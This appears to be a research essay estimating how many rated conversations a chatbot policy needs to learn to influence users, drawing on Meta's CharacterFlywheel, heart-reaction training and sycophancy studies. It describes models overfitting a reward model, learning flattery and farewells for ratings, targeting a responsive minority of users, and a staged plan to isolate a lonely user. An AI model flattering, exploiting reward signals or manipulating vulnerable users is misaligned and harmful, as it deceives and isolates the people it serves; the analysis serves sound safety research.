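Unlike star ratings, comparisons also leave out leniency, because the same person judges both replies. The nearest evidence in recent preference data comes from HelpSteer3-Preference, where annotators from one contractor mostly called a reply "better" or "much better", while those from another more often called it "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the first contractor may have trained its annotators to be more decisive, or that the second group had easier questions. How strongly people express a preference isn't quite the same as leniency,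 but the difference shows that different raters can mean different things by the same number.

To measure how much users differ in leniency, a developer can take users who have rated several conversations and calculate how much of the variance in ratings lies between users. If that share is 40%, subtracting each user's average from their ratings would cut the number of conversations needed by up to 40%. But few users rate often enough for this. The Google data had about 120 rated conversations for 372 people, so subtracting averages would have left most of the noise from leniency in the signal.

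### Random noise and systematic bias

Raters can agree closely without rewarding quality. If they all like flattery, they will agree about flattering replies, and their judgements will look reliable. Unlike random noise, this shared preference doesn't average out over many ratings.

The compliment adds 0.12 stars to ratings with a standard deviation of 1.2. If half of the rated conversations contain the compliment, the standard error of the difference between the two halves is 2.4/√n stars, where n is the total number of rated conversations. With 400 conversations, the standard error is 0.12 stars, as large as the effect. With 40,000, it falls to 0.012 stars, a tenth of the effect. Other influences on the ratings, such as late trains and bad moods, have then mostly averaged out, and the users' liking for compliments is easy to detect.

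Averaging several raters, or dropping the pairs they dispute, reduces random errors but keeps any bias the raters share. A developer who cleans the data this way to help the chatbot learn about quality therefore also makes the raters' shared preference for flattery easier to learn.

### Meta's experience with user signals

The fullest account of these problems in a real product comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was engagement, which Meta divided into breadth (how regularly users were active during a week) and depth (how much active users did).

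For each new version, annotators picked the more engaging reply from each pair. The team trained a reward model to predict their choices, then trained the chatbot further to score higher on that model. The team also trained "user signal models" on live traffic to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes or react with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart.

After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight new versions against their predecessors on randomly chosen users for seven days each. Seven of the eight raised engagement, by as much as 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some of the gain came from better service. Letting the chatbot send pictures seems to have added about 2% to breadth in each of two versions, and wrongful refusals in user traffic fell from over 20% of replies to under 5% over the whole project. The replies also became more cheerful, and the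 share judged positive in tone rose from about 45% to 60%. The tests show that training on subjective judgements can change what real users do, but they can't separate the effects of these changes, so they don't show that the chatbot learned to influence users.

The team also tested how much random disagreement between annotators reduces a reward model's accuracy. Three annotators judged each pair. One reward model trained only on pairs where all three agreed, and another trained on one randomly chosen judgement per pair. On a test set of unanimous pairs, both reached about 71% accuracy, up from 67% for an untrained baseline. On a test set of single judgements, the baseline scored 59.0% and the two trained models 59.0% and 60.2%. Noise in the test data therefore made the improvement from training hard to detect, though noise in the training data had little effect.

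Version 12 was the failure, leaving breadth flat and lowering depth by 2.9%. On user traffic, the reward model had scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On internal traffic, which came from staff and contractors, its win rate was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had overfitted to the reward model, moving towards replies that the model could not score reliably. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. The chatbot had learned to get very high scores from the reward model, but those scores no longer matched users' behaviour, so version 12 does not prove that the signal was too poor to learn from.

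Nie and colleagues also found four biases in the user signals that more data would not remove. A chatbot can learn from a bias only if its own messages can change what earns the reward. This differs between Meta's set-up, which trained one reply at a time with the earlier conversation fixed, and one that gives a single reward for the whole conversation.

The first bias is that the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down differed between types of chat, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A signal model could therefore predict ratings by recognising the type of chat and ignoring the quality of the reply. When a chat is already romantic, the extra approval applies to every reply the chatbot might give next, so it is only noise, like a user's leniency. Over a whole conversation, though, a chatbot could learn to exploit the bias by steering towards romance, where ratings are higher.

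Carry-over from earlier turns changes in the same way. Scores from the signal models depended too much on how satisfied the user had seemed before the latest reply. The chatbot couldn't affect that earlier satisfaction in Meta's set-up, but with one reward per conversation it can do so by putting the user in a good mood early on, which is influence across turns.

Late feedback has the opposite effect. Users often gave a thumbs-up to a concrete answer but not to the clarifying question before it. If each reply gets its own reward, the chatbot can learn to skip the question and write a long answer straight away. This is a bad habit, but it doesn't depend on changing the user. Rewarding the whole conversation would largely prevent it, because the question would be rewarded along with the answer.

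The remaining bias comes from friendly endings. Users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when phrases such as "have a good night" are common. A signal model trained on these logs can learn to score pleasantries and flattery highly even if they didn't cause the click, and a chatbot trained on its scores would then learn to produce them. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy problem that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. A chatbot trained directly on live ratings would learn to produce friendly farewells only if they make a thumbs-up more likely. That seems plausible, but confirming it would take more than logs.

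Because of these biases and the failure of version 12, the team decided not to use the user signal models directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. They kept two of the models, which predicted continued chat and thumbs-up, to help rank candidate replies when choosing examples for fine-tuning. Nie and colleagues relied mainly on annotators partly because they considered user signals "inherently noisy". But they objected to using the signals directly because the chatbot would exploit them, which it could do only if it could learn from them.

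A smaller experiment shows that a habit can also spread without being rewarded. The team hid all emojis from the reward model, and the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. So an increase in flattery during training would not by itself prove that the ratings caused it.

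### The dispute over feedback in chat logs

Users also give feedback in words, such as "that's wrong" or "great, thanks", and researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. In the later turns, more than half of the users' messages contained feedback, and very little of it was positive.

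Liu and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite replies that users had criticised, with or without seeing the criticism, and trained two small models on the results. Showing GPT-4o-mini the criticism improved the small models' scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but lowered their scores in all four on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions. A simpler method, which encouraged replies that users had praised and discouraged those they had criticised, also gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues concluded that such feedback is a noisy learning signal.

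In a September 2026 reply, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argue that the feedback is useful and that the usual evaluation hides its value. They had two models revise criticised responses from real conversations, with and without the feedback. The larger model resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, and the smaller model in 53% and 26%. They then asked a strong language model to compare the two revisions in cases where only the one made with feedback had fixed the problem. It preferred that revision in only 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. A separate analysis suggested that such judges favour improvements in style.

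The reply also has weaknesses. A language model judged whether each complaint had been fixed, and on the real conversations its judgments agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (a kappa of 0.24). Agreement was much better, at 0.81, on errors the researchers had planted, and feedback helped there too. Saying only that something was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys, produced roughly a third of the gain from a full correction. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only revisions and trained no model on the feedback, so they haven't shown that Liu and colleagues' training runs would have looked better under a fairer test.

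Both groups were asking whether feedback leads to better answers. A signal that is poor for that purpose can still train a model to please users. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and in examples they read, users praised the chatbot for going along with requests it should have refused. Training on that praise would push a model consistently towards compliance, and a benchmark of answer quality could easily miss the change. To find out whether a training run has taught a model to influence users, a developer therefore has to count how often it does so on the same set of conversations before and after training.

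## Calculating how many conversations the policy needs

An experimenter can use the effect size and the noise to calculate how many conversations would show that flattery raises ratings. For a policy, the calculation also needs the behaviour frequency, p, which is the share of conversations in which the policy already shows the behaviour. This frequency matters because a policy learns only from the replies it writes. If it flatters users in one conversation in a thousand, a million conversations contain only a thousand examples of flattery.

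### A policy with one choice

Imagine a policy that makes a single choice in each conversation: to pay the user a compliment or not. It has one adjustable parameter, θ, the log-odds of a compliment, so p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Let B be 1 in a conversation with a compliment and 0 in one without. For this policy, the gradient term in the update rule is simply B − p. If A is the advantage, measured in standard deviations of the reward, each conversation contributes

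$$g = A\,(B-p)$$

to the update of θ. With p = 0.1, a conversation that contains a compliment and gets a rating one standard deviation above average contributes +0.9. A conversation with the same rating and no compliment contributes −0.1.

To find the average update, write A₁ for the average advantage with a compliment and A₀ for the average without one. Compliments occur in a share p of conversations and carry a weight of 1 − p, while the other conversations make up a share 1 − p and carry a weight of −p. So

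$$E[g] = p(1-p)A_1 - (1-p)\,p\,A_0 = p(1-p)\,d$$

because A₁ − A₀ is the effect size. If the effect is small, almost all the variation in A is unrelated to B, and the variance of their product is close to the product of their variances, which are 1 and p(1 − p):

$$\mathrm{Var}[g] \approx p(1-p)$$

Over N conversations, the average updates add up to Np(1 − p)d, and the random spread of the total is √(Np(1 − p)). The first divided by the second is d√(Np(1 − p)). Setting this equal to z, the number of standard errors required, gives

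$$N = \frac{z^2}{p(1-p)\,d^2}$$

With z = 2, the total update points towards the behaviour about 98% of the time. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) defines a parameter's signal-to-noise ratio in the same way, as the size of its average update divided by the standard deviation of its updates. For one conversation with this toy policy, the ratio is d√(p(1 − p)).

The factor p(1 − p) also appears in a more general analysis, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). They prove that when an idealised training process maximises reward subject to a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, a behaviour's frequency changes in proportion to p(1 − p) times a gap in reward between replies with and without the behaviour. Under weak training pressure, this is the gap between the average rewards. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so it gives the direction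 in which training moves the policy but not how many conversations are needed to find that direction.

The toy calculation assumes that the developer subtracts a baseline from each rating. Suppose ratings average 4 stars with a standard deviation of 1.2. With the average as baseline, the factor multiplying the gradient has a mean square of 1.2² = 1.44. With raw ratings, the mean square is 4² + 1.2² = 17.4, so the policy would need about twelve times as many conversations. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), the best baseline is the expected reward for each prompt, which removes more noise than one average for all prompts.

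### Drift and random wandering

The average updates all point the same way, so their sum, the drift, grows in proportion to N. The random parts partly cancel, so the wandering they cause grows only with the square root of N. The table shows both for a behaviour with p = 0.1 and d = 0.02, in multiples of the step size.

| Conversations | Drift | Random spread | Chance that the total points towards the behaviour |
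|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 9.5 | 58% |
| 10,000 | 18 | 30 | 73% |
| 111,000 | 200 | 100 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,800 | 300 | over 99.9% |

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, prove the same split for a related method, in which a model learns to predict written criticism of its answers. Over T updates, the mean update adds a term that grows with T² to the average squared distance the parameters move, and the variance adds a term that grows with T.

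N counts the conversations in the whole training run. If the steps are small enough that the policy changes slowly, a thousand updates of 111 conversations each carry about as much signal as one update of 111,000. This is true even though each small update is nearly all noise, and *SPEED-RL* (2025) shows that the expected improvement from a single step becomes negligible as the signal-to-noise ratio approaches zero.

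In experiments on simulated robots, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018, *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*) compared single updates based on the usual 2,000 or so actions with a close approximation of the true gradient, based on ten million. The correlation was poor, and in some cases zero or negative. The agents still kept improving throughout training. Ilyas and colleagues could not fully explain why, but updates that move slightly toward improvement on average, with much larger random movement, would produce this pattern.

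Training can have an effect with fewer than N conversations. After 10,000 conversations, the behaviour in the table is still more likely to have become more frequent than less frequent. If a chatbot had a hundred independent behaviours with the same p and d, about 73 of them would have received a net push upwards by then, although nobody could predict which. A developer who tracks one behaviour could easily miss the overall shift towards influence.

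### What different effect sizes require

The next table gives N for z = 2.

| Effect size (d) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 180 | 490 | 4,500 | 44,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 4,400 | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.02 | 40,000 | 111,000 | 1 million | 10 million |

Suppose that adding a worked example to an explanation improves ratings by 0.3 standard deviations, and that the policy already does this in a tenth of conversations. The policy needs about 490 rated conversations to learn to do this more often. For a form of influence that is equally common but improves ratings by only 0.02 standard deviations, it needs about 111,000. The number of conversations needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so an effect 15 times smaller takes 225 times as many.

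For a rare behaviour, the number of examples of it matters more than the number of conversations. An effect of 0.02 requires roughly 10,000 examples, whether they come from a million conversations or ten million. The table uses the behaviour's frequency at the start of training, so it overstates the number of conversations needed when a rare behaviour steadily becomes more common.

An effect of 0.02 is very small, equal to one extra star in every 42 conversations if ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars. The experiments on flattery gave about 0.33, and even the more cautious guess of 0.1 requires only 4,400 conversations if the behaviour appears in 10% of them. A product that collects 20,000 ratings a day would have that many in a few hours. At the same frequency, an effect of 0.02 requires 111,000 conversations, which would take six days. If the behaviour is rare enough to require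 ten million, collecting them would take about 500 days. Small effects are therefore a good argument against learned influence only when the behaviour is also rare or the developer has few ratings.

The formula is closely related to the one that companies use to plan A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen users. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard rule for a test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect:

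$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\ \text{per version}$$

where δ is the difference in the average outcome and σ the standard deviation. The formula for the policy gives the same result with p = 0.5 and z = 2.8. The figure of 2.8 is the usual threshold for statistical significance, 1.96, plus a margin of 0.84 so that the result exceeds the threshold 80% of the time. Training has no such threshold. With z = 2, a policy is very likely to be moving towards a behaviour, but an A/B test with the same amount of information would fail to detect the behaviour's effect about half the time. A developer who finds no significant effect of flattery on ratings can't conclude that the policy won't learn it.

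General theoretical guarantees increase more steeply as the effect gets smaller. *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (Paczolay, Papini and colleagues, 2026) studies how many episodes a policy gradient needs to reach a point where the true gradient is smaller than some tolerance ε. The number is proportional to 1/ε⁴ for the basic method and 1/ε³ for the improved one. At equal frequencies, the gradient from an effect of 0.02 is 15 times smaller than that from an effect of 0.3. Making the tolerance 15 times stricter would multiply the first guarantee by about 50,000 and the second by about 3,400, rather than by 225, the square of 15.

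But these guarantees are for a harder task: reaching a point where no small change improves the policy, on any sufficiently smooth problem. Paczolay and colleagues also prove that no method can do better in a certain black-box model, but add that this limit does not apply directly to ordinary training. Learning to influence users requires much less, since the policy only has to move in one direction and doesn't have to finish learning everything else.

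### Rare reactions

Some rewards are much rarer than star ratings. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model for Meta's AI assistant to earn more heart reactions, which users gave to only about 0.1% of messages. If a message scores 1 with a heart and 0 without, the standard deviation is √(0.001 × 0.999), or 0.032. A behaviour that makes hearts 28% more common raises the average by 0.00028, so its effect size is about 0.009.

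Han and colleagues compared a baseline model with two trained versions, using at least a million prompts for each. The version trained more strongly towards hearts received 28% more than the baseline, a very clear result. The milder version received 9.7% more, with a 95% interval from under 1% to about 19%. Under the rule from Zhou and colleagues, with the variance at the base rate, an 80% chance of detecting a 28% increase requires about 200,000 messages per version. A 1% increase would require about 157 million.

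These numbers are for telling two models apart. To see what a policy would need, take a habit that Han and colleagues found in their strongest version, of saying "bye" too often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, and the baseline model used the word in 0.72% of its replies. Suppose the farewell itself caused the difference. The variance is then larger among messages with "bye", because 0.2% of them get hearts, and for such a rare behaviour it is this variance that matters:

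$$N \approx \frac{2^2 \times 0.002}{0.0072 \times 0.001^2} \approx 1.1\ \text{million messages}$$

The training data included 100,000 messages with hearts. At a rate of 0.1%, collecting them would have taken about 100 million messages. The signal was much stronger than the calculation requires, although the team first used it to train a reward model instead of training on the hearts directly. In the strongest version, the share of replies with "bye" rose to 2.8%.

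Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, which can make a test look more precise than it is. In an A/B test, each user sees only one version, so a user who reacts often adds hearts only to that version. Zhou and colleagues give an example of a test that seemed to need 1,440 sessions but needed almost 4,000 after accounting for users having several sessions each. This correction matters less for training on ratings, because the policy makes a new choice in each conversation.

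Song and colleagues also prove a general limit for rare rewards. If only a share e of samples earns any reward, the signal-to-noise ratio per sample is at most √e for any behaviour. Samples without a reward contribute nothing, so the average update shrinks in proportion to e, while the typical size of an update shrinks only in proportion to √e. It therefore takes at least on the order of 1/e samples just to tell whether a behaviour should be made more or less likely. For hearts, the ratio is at most 0.032 and the minimum is on the order of 1,000 messages.

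The proof makes several assumptions:

- The reward lies between 0 and 1 and is exactly zero outside the rare event.
- Each interaction has a single turn.
- The policy has a simple log-linear form.
- All samples come from the starting policy, as they roughly do early in training.
- There is no baseline.
- The noise is the root mean square of the update, not its standard deviation.

The missing baseline makes little difference for hearts, because their average is close to zero. But the limit doesn't apply to star ratings, because even an unhappy user gives at least one star.

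This limit is a minimum, and most behaviours need far more. For "bye", the ratio per message is about 0.002, well below the 0.032 that the limit allows. Rarity alone therefore rules out learning only in very small training runs. The example needs most of its million messages because the farewell is uncommon and most hearts are unrelated to it.

A reward that nearly every reply earns is also a poor signal. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) proves that, for binary rewards and several attempts at one question, the gradient signal is largest when half of the attempts succeed. If 99% of raters click thumbs-up, most of the information comes from the other 1%.

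### Whether quality swamps influence

Groff's objection was that the gain from better recommendations would swamp any gain from changing the user. To test this for a chatbot, give the toy policy a second choice, whether to include a worked example, with its own parameter. The policy makes the two choices independently, and the reward is

$$R = b + d_q(B_q-p_q) + d_u(B_u-p_u) + \varepsilon$$

where q stands for the quality improvement and u for the influence. The average update of the influence parameter is

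$$E[g_u] = p_u(1-p_u)\,d_u$$

The effect of quality, d_q, no longer appears because worked examples are equally common in conversations with and without a compliment, so they raise both averages equally. The average updates for quality and influence add together without offsetting each other.

Differences in quality can still make influence harder to detect by adding variation to the ratings, but they add little. A worked example that appears in half of conversations and has an effect of 0.3 accounts for 0.25 × 0.3², or about 2%, of the variance. Removing that variation would reduce the 111,000 conversations needed by only 2,500. Even if all differences in quality together made up half of the variance, removing them would only halve the number needed.

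When a reward model or a simulated user gives the reward, developers can remove part of this variation by comparing several replies to the same prompt, as GRPO does. If 40% of the variance comes from differences between prompts, the number of conversations needed falls from 111,000 to about 67,000. The number needed for quality falls by the same proportion.

In a real model, thousands of choices share the same parameters. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes the update from one output as a sum of thousands of token terms, most of which have nothing to do with the reward. Pernot and Retault prove that choices that don't affect the reward contribute nothing to the average update. The probabilities of the options always add up to 1, so if all the options earn the same reward, the pushes towards them cancel on average. These choices still add variance, which the toy policy leaves out and which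 grows with every later turn of a long conversation. But this noise makes both influence and quality harder to learn, so it doesn't favour either.

A better version of the swamping argument is that training can move the policy only so far, and larger effects account for most of that movement. In experiments by Han and colleagues, raising the weight on hearts lowered helpfulness by 4% in the milder version and 16% in the stronger one. They attribute this to a fixed optimisation budget, in which more effort on one goal leaves less for the others. One common form of budget is a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

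The idealised training process in Shapira and colleagues can show how much. It multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), up to a constant, where r is the reward and β is the training pressure. If the effects of independent behaviours add up, as in the toy policy, the process multiplies the odds of each behaviour by e^(βd), with rewards measured in standard deviations. Suppose the pressure is strong enough to multiply the odds of a worked example by ten. The table shows the effect on three behaviours that all start at 10%.

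| Behaviour | Effect size | Frequency after training |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.3 | 53% |
| Flattery, cautious estimate | 0.1 | 19% |
| Very weak influence | 0.02 | 11.5% |

This calculation assumes unlimited data, so it ignores noise. The policy learns even the weakest influence, but barely changes how often it uses it. Groff's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about how much influence the policy learns than as a claim that it can't learn any. The argument also depends on the penalty, because the small shifts can add up if a developer relaxes it or keeps resetting the starting point to the latest model.

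### A responsive minority

All of these calculations use the average effect across users. An average of 0.02 could mean that every user responds slightly, or that 2% of users respond strongly, with an effect size of 1, and the rest don't respond at all. The difference matters only if the policy treats users differently. A language model can do that, and some users reveal a lot about themselves in what they write.

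If the model can recognise the responsive users, it can learn a separate frequency for them. With p = 0.1, it needs 4/(0.09 × 1²), or about 44, conversations with those users. They make up 2% of users, so collecting 44 of their conversations takes about 2,200 conversations in total. If the same average effect were spread evenly over all users, the model would need 111,000 conversations.

More generally, if the whole effect comes from a recognisable share f of users, the effect among them is d/f, and

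$$N_f = \frac{z^2}{f\,p(1-p)\,(d/f)^2} = f\,N$$

The number of conversations needed falls in proportion to the share of users among whom the model can place the responsive ones, so imperfect recognition still helps. If the model can only narrow them down to a tenth of all users, the effect in that tenth is 0.2 and the policy needs about 11,000 conversations. The figure of 2,200 is rough, because the 44 conversations with responsive users would include only four or five examples of the behaviour. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot with the same share of exploitable users, 2%.

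The average can mislead even more when the other users dislike the behaviour. Suppose the behaviour still raises ratings by 1 standard deviation among the 2%, but lowers them by 0.02 standard deviations among everyone else. The average effect is only 0.0004, and the basic formula gives about 280 million conversations. The model could still learn to target the 2% after roughly 2,200 conversations, and to avoid the behaviour with everyone else after a little over 100,000. An A/B test of the behaviour on all users would almost certainly fail to detect an effect.

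Shapira and colleagues found something similar across prompts. They took factual questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, agreement scored higher on average. When they sampled several replies from a chatbot and kept the highest-scoring one, larger samples made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The experiment involved no live users, and each prompt had its own set of replies to choose from, so it doesn't show that a model could learn to recognise the prompts on which agreement scores higher.

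Among the most common uses of the assistant in the hearts experiment, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, all of which a model can easily recognise from the text. This suggests that effects differ between recognisable contexts. But many users have conversations of these kinds, and Han and colleagues did not measure how the response varied from person to person, so the result does not show that a small group of users accounts for most of the effect.

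A developer should therefore estimate d separately for groups that the model could plausibly tell apart, such as users who mention loneliness or who ask for reassurance, and calculate how many conversations the policy needs for each. With many groups, a few will seem responsive by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, testing fifty groups with no real effect would produce two or three false positives, so the developer would need to test the groups that seemed most responsive again on new conversations.

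## Adjusting for long conversations with one reward at the end

The toy policy made one choice and was rated immediately afterward. In a longer chat, a compliment may come in the first reply and the rating after the tenth. Under equal credit, each of the ten replies gets the whole advantage rather than a tenth of it. The difficulty is that the rating also reflects the nine later replies.

### Noise from later turns

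*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) analysed this difficulty by dividing a task into three phases. In phase 1, the agent does something that earns no immediate reward, such as picking up a key. In phase 2, it spends a while on an unrelated activity with varying rewards. In phase 3, it uses the key to open a door and collects a further reward behind it.

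The update multiplies the gradient for a phase 1 action by all the reward that follows, less a baseline. Phase 2 rewards don't depend on what the agent did in phase 1, so their contribution averages out to zero, and the average update is the same as if phase 2 did not exist. But they still add to the variance:

$$\mathrm{SNR} \approx \frac{\lVert E[\Delta\theta]\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}(R_2)\,C + V_0}$$

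Here R₂ is the total reward in phase 2, C depends on the policy but not on the rewards, and V₀ is the variance of the update in the same task without phase 2. The formula gives the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, as defined for the toy policy, so the number of conversations needed is inversely proportional to that square.

For the toy policy, C is p(1 − p), and the formula for the number of conversations becomes

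$$N = \frac{z^2\,(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}{p(1-p)\,\Delta^2}$$

where Δ is the effect of the compliment in stars, σ₁² is the variance of ratings without the later turns, and σ₂² is the variance that the later turns add.

Suppose ratings of one-turn conversations have a variance of 1, and each of nine further turns independently adds 0.25. The total variance is 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25, so the policy needs 3.25 times as many conversations. For a compliment with an effect size of 0.1 and a frequency of 10%, the number rises from 4,400 to about 14,000. With a hundred turns, the policy would need about 26 times as many conversations as with one turn.

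Ratings on a five-star scale can't keep spreading out as conversations get longer. Users may instead give something like an average, which would shrink the compliment's effect on the rating. This doesn't change the result, because rescaling a rating changes the effect and the spread by the same factor.

This correction applies only to effect sizes measured in conversations shorter than those in training. The 0.33 for flattery came from eight-round chats, so its standard deviation already includes the noise of a conversation that long.

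The example also assumes that only the first reply can contain the compliment. If any of the ten replies can, and each compliment adds equally to the rating, the policy has ten chances to learn from each conversation. Training then takes 3.25/10, or about a third, of the conversations it would take if each had one turn. The tenth compliment probably adds less to the rating than the first, but a single rating at the end is still a better signal for behavior repeated throughout the conversation than for behavior that occurs only in the first reply.

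Hung and colleagues tested how noise affects learning in a simulated 3D world. The agent had five seconds to find a coloured square, spent 30 seconds collecting apples, and then had to pick the matching colour from four. When the apples were worth nothing, agents that gave nearly full weight to later rewards learned to look for the square. When each apple was worth one point, they learned more slowly, and at five points all the standard agents failed. The delay was the same in each version. Raising the variance of the apple rewards without changing their average also stopped the agents from learning, so the obstacle was noise rather than delay.

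These failures also show that the toy formula gives only a minimum number of episodes when the behaviour takes many steps. At five points per apple, the phase 2 rewards had a standard deviation of about 25 points, and having seen the square was worth about 7 points, or roughly 0.27 standard deviations. By the formula, a policy that could choose directly to look at the square would learn to do so within a few thousand episodes, even if it rarely looked at first. But the agents had to find the square through a long series of movements, and some discounted later rewards so steeply that the final one had almost no weight.

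The ratio rises in proportion to the amount of data, but Hung and colleagues point out that some level of variance will overwhelm any given amount of averaging. Their algorithm uses the agent's memory to link the final phase to the first and sends credit directly between them. It learned the task when apples were worth five points, and learned it faster than the standard agents had when apples were worth nothing.

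### Learning without a model of the user

A policy gradient needs no theory of its users, and this remains true when an early compliment affects the rating only through the user's mood. The average update for the toy policy is a covariance:

$$E[A(B-p)] = \mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

It measures how much the compliment and the advantage vary together. They vary together because of the user's mood, which isn't included in the calculation.

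The task with the key illustrates this. In the last phase, the best action is to walk to the door, whatever happened earlier, so the agent never needs to remember the key. Agents with a simple memory and no discounting still learned to fetch the key when the apple rewards varied little, but they did worse as the variance increased.

Some methods do need to detect the user's mood. They reduce noise by replacing part of the later reward with a second network's prediction of it. A compliment then gets full credit only if the prediction rises afterward, which requires the network to find some sign of the better mood in the text.

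### When every step has to succeed

So far, we have assumed that each turn adds to the rating regardless of the others. Learning is much harder when the reward comes only if all n steps of a task succeed. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) analysed this case in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*. Here p is the chance that one step succeeds, not the behaviour frequency. If the steps are independent, only a share pⁿ of attempts earn a reward. The average update scales as npⁿ⁻¹ and its random spread as npⁿᐟ²⁻¹, so the squared signal-to-noise ratio shrinks in proportion to pⁿ.

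With p = 0.5, going from one step to ten makes the squared ratio roughly 500 times smaller, compared with only 3.25 times smaller in the example with noisy later turns.

Fu and colleagues also analysed a reward equal to the share of steps completed. This reward is still one number at the end, but it reflects partial success. Under some conditions on how the steps depend on each other, its squared ratio falls only like 1/n for n steps, so ten times as many steps require about ten times as many attempts.

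They then trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on synthetic mathematics problems of three lengths. The table shows the share it solved after the same amount of training.

| Reward | Squared ratio as n grows | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| One number, for a correct final answer | Falls like pⁿ | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
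| One number, for the share of steps reached | Falls like 1/n | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| A separate number for each segment | Constant if each step needs the last, rises like n if steps are independent | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

At eight steps, a single reward for the final answer worked about as well as separate rewards for each segment. At 16 steps, the model learned very little from the final-answer reward, while a single reward for partial progress still worked fairly well. At 24 steps, neither kind of single reward helped much, so the slower decline in theory did not guarantee that the model would learn within the available training.

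### One remark or a plan

A star rating usually reflects partial success, so a user who found half of the conversation helpful can give three stars. A single flattering remark is therefore a case where later turns add noise to the rating, and a longer conversation makes the remark's effect only modestly harder to learn.

A plan can take far more conversations to learn than a single remark if its steps only work together. For example, a chatbot might get a lonely user to confide in it, then cast doubt on the user's friends, then present itself as the only one who understands. Suppose each step occurs independently in 10% of conversations, and all three together raise the rating by 0.3 standard deviations, but one or two have no effect. The first step raises the rating only when the other two also happen, which is 1% of the time, so its average effect is 0.003 standard deviations. The toy policy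 would need about 4.9 million conversations to learn that step, compared with about 490 for a single remark with an effect of 0.3 and the same frequency.

If each step also pleases the user a little on its own, the policy can learn the steps separately. If each has an effect of 0.1, this takes 4,400 conversations, or several times that in long chats. Learning also gets easier as the steps become more common. If the second and third steps already appear in half of conversations, the average effect of the first rises to 0.075, and the policy needs about 7,900 conversations.

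The sceptic's objection about early moves is therefore strong against a plan whose early steps earn nothing, or annoy the user, until the whole plan succeeds. It is much weaker against flattery, reassurance and false reports of success, which need no plan. The simulated recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained did learn a strategy in stages, but it received a reward for every click along the way.

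### Return visits and surrogates

The gap between a message and its reward is longest when a developer rewards return visits. Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, studied this problem on a Google recommendation platform with billions of users. Of two million people who visited rarely, only about 2.3% had become frequent visitors five months later. When the researchers followed users for ten months, those who became frequent visitors took 15 weeks on average to do so. They describe the connection between a single recommendation and such an outcome as weak.

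A rough calculation shows how weak the training signal could be. Suppose one type of recommendation raises a user's chance of becoming a frequent visitor by 1% in relative terms, from 2.3% to 2.323%. The standard deviation of this outcome is 0.15, so the effect size is about 0.0015. If the toy policy makes this recommendation 10% of the time, it needs about 19 million users, and each result takes five months to arrive. Some platforms have that many users, but few chatbots do.

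Wang and colleagues therefore looked for surrogates, meaning earlier behaviour that predicts whether a user will return more often. They trained a statistical model on what infrequent visitors did in their first four weeks. Given one user who later became a frequent visitor and one who did not, the model ranked them correctly about 69% of the time. The most consistent predictors were the variety of topics a user looked at and how soon they came back to the homepage.

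They then built each predictor into the reward for a recommendation. One version gave a larger reward if the recommended item widened the user's range of topics. The other multiplied the reward by 11 if the user soon returned to the homepage and engaged properly with something there. In live tests, the first version raised a proxy measure of long-term visiting, and the second raised visiting frequency, mainly among people who had visited rarely.

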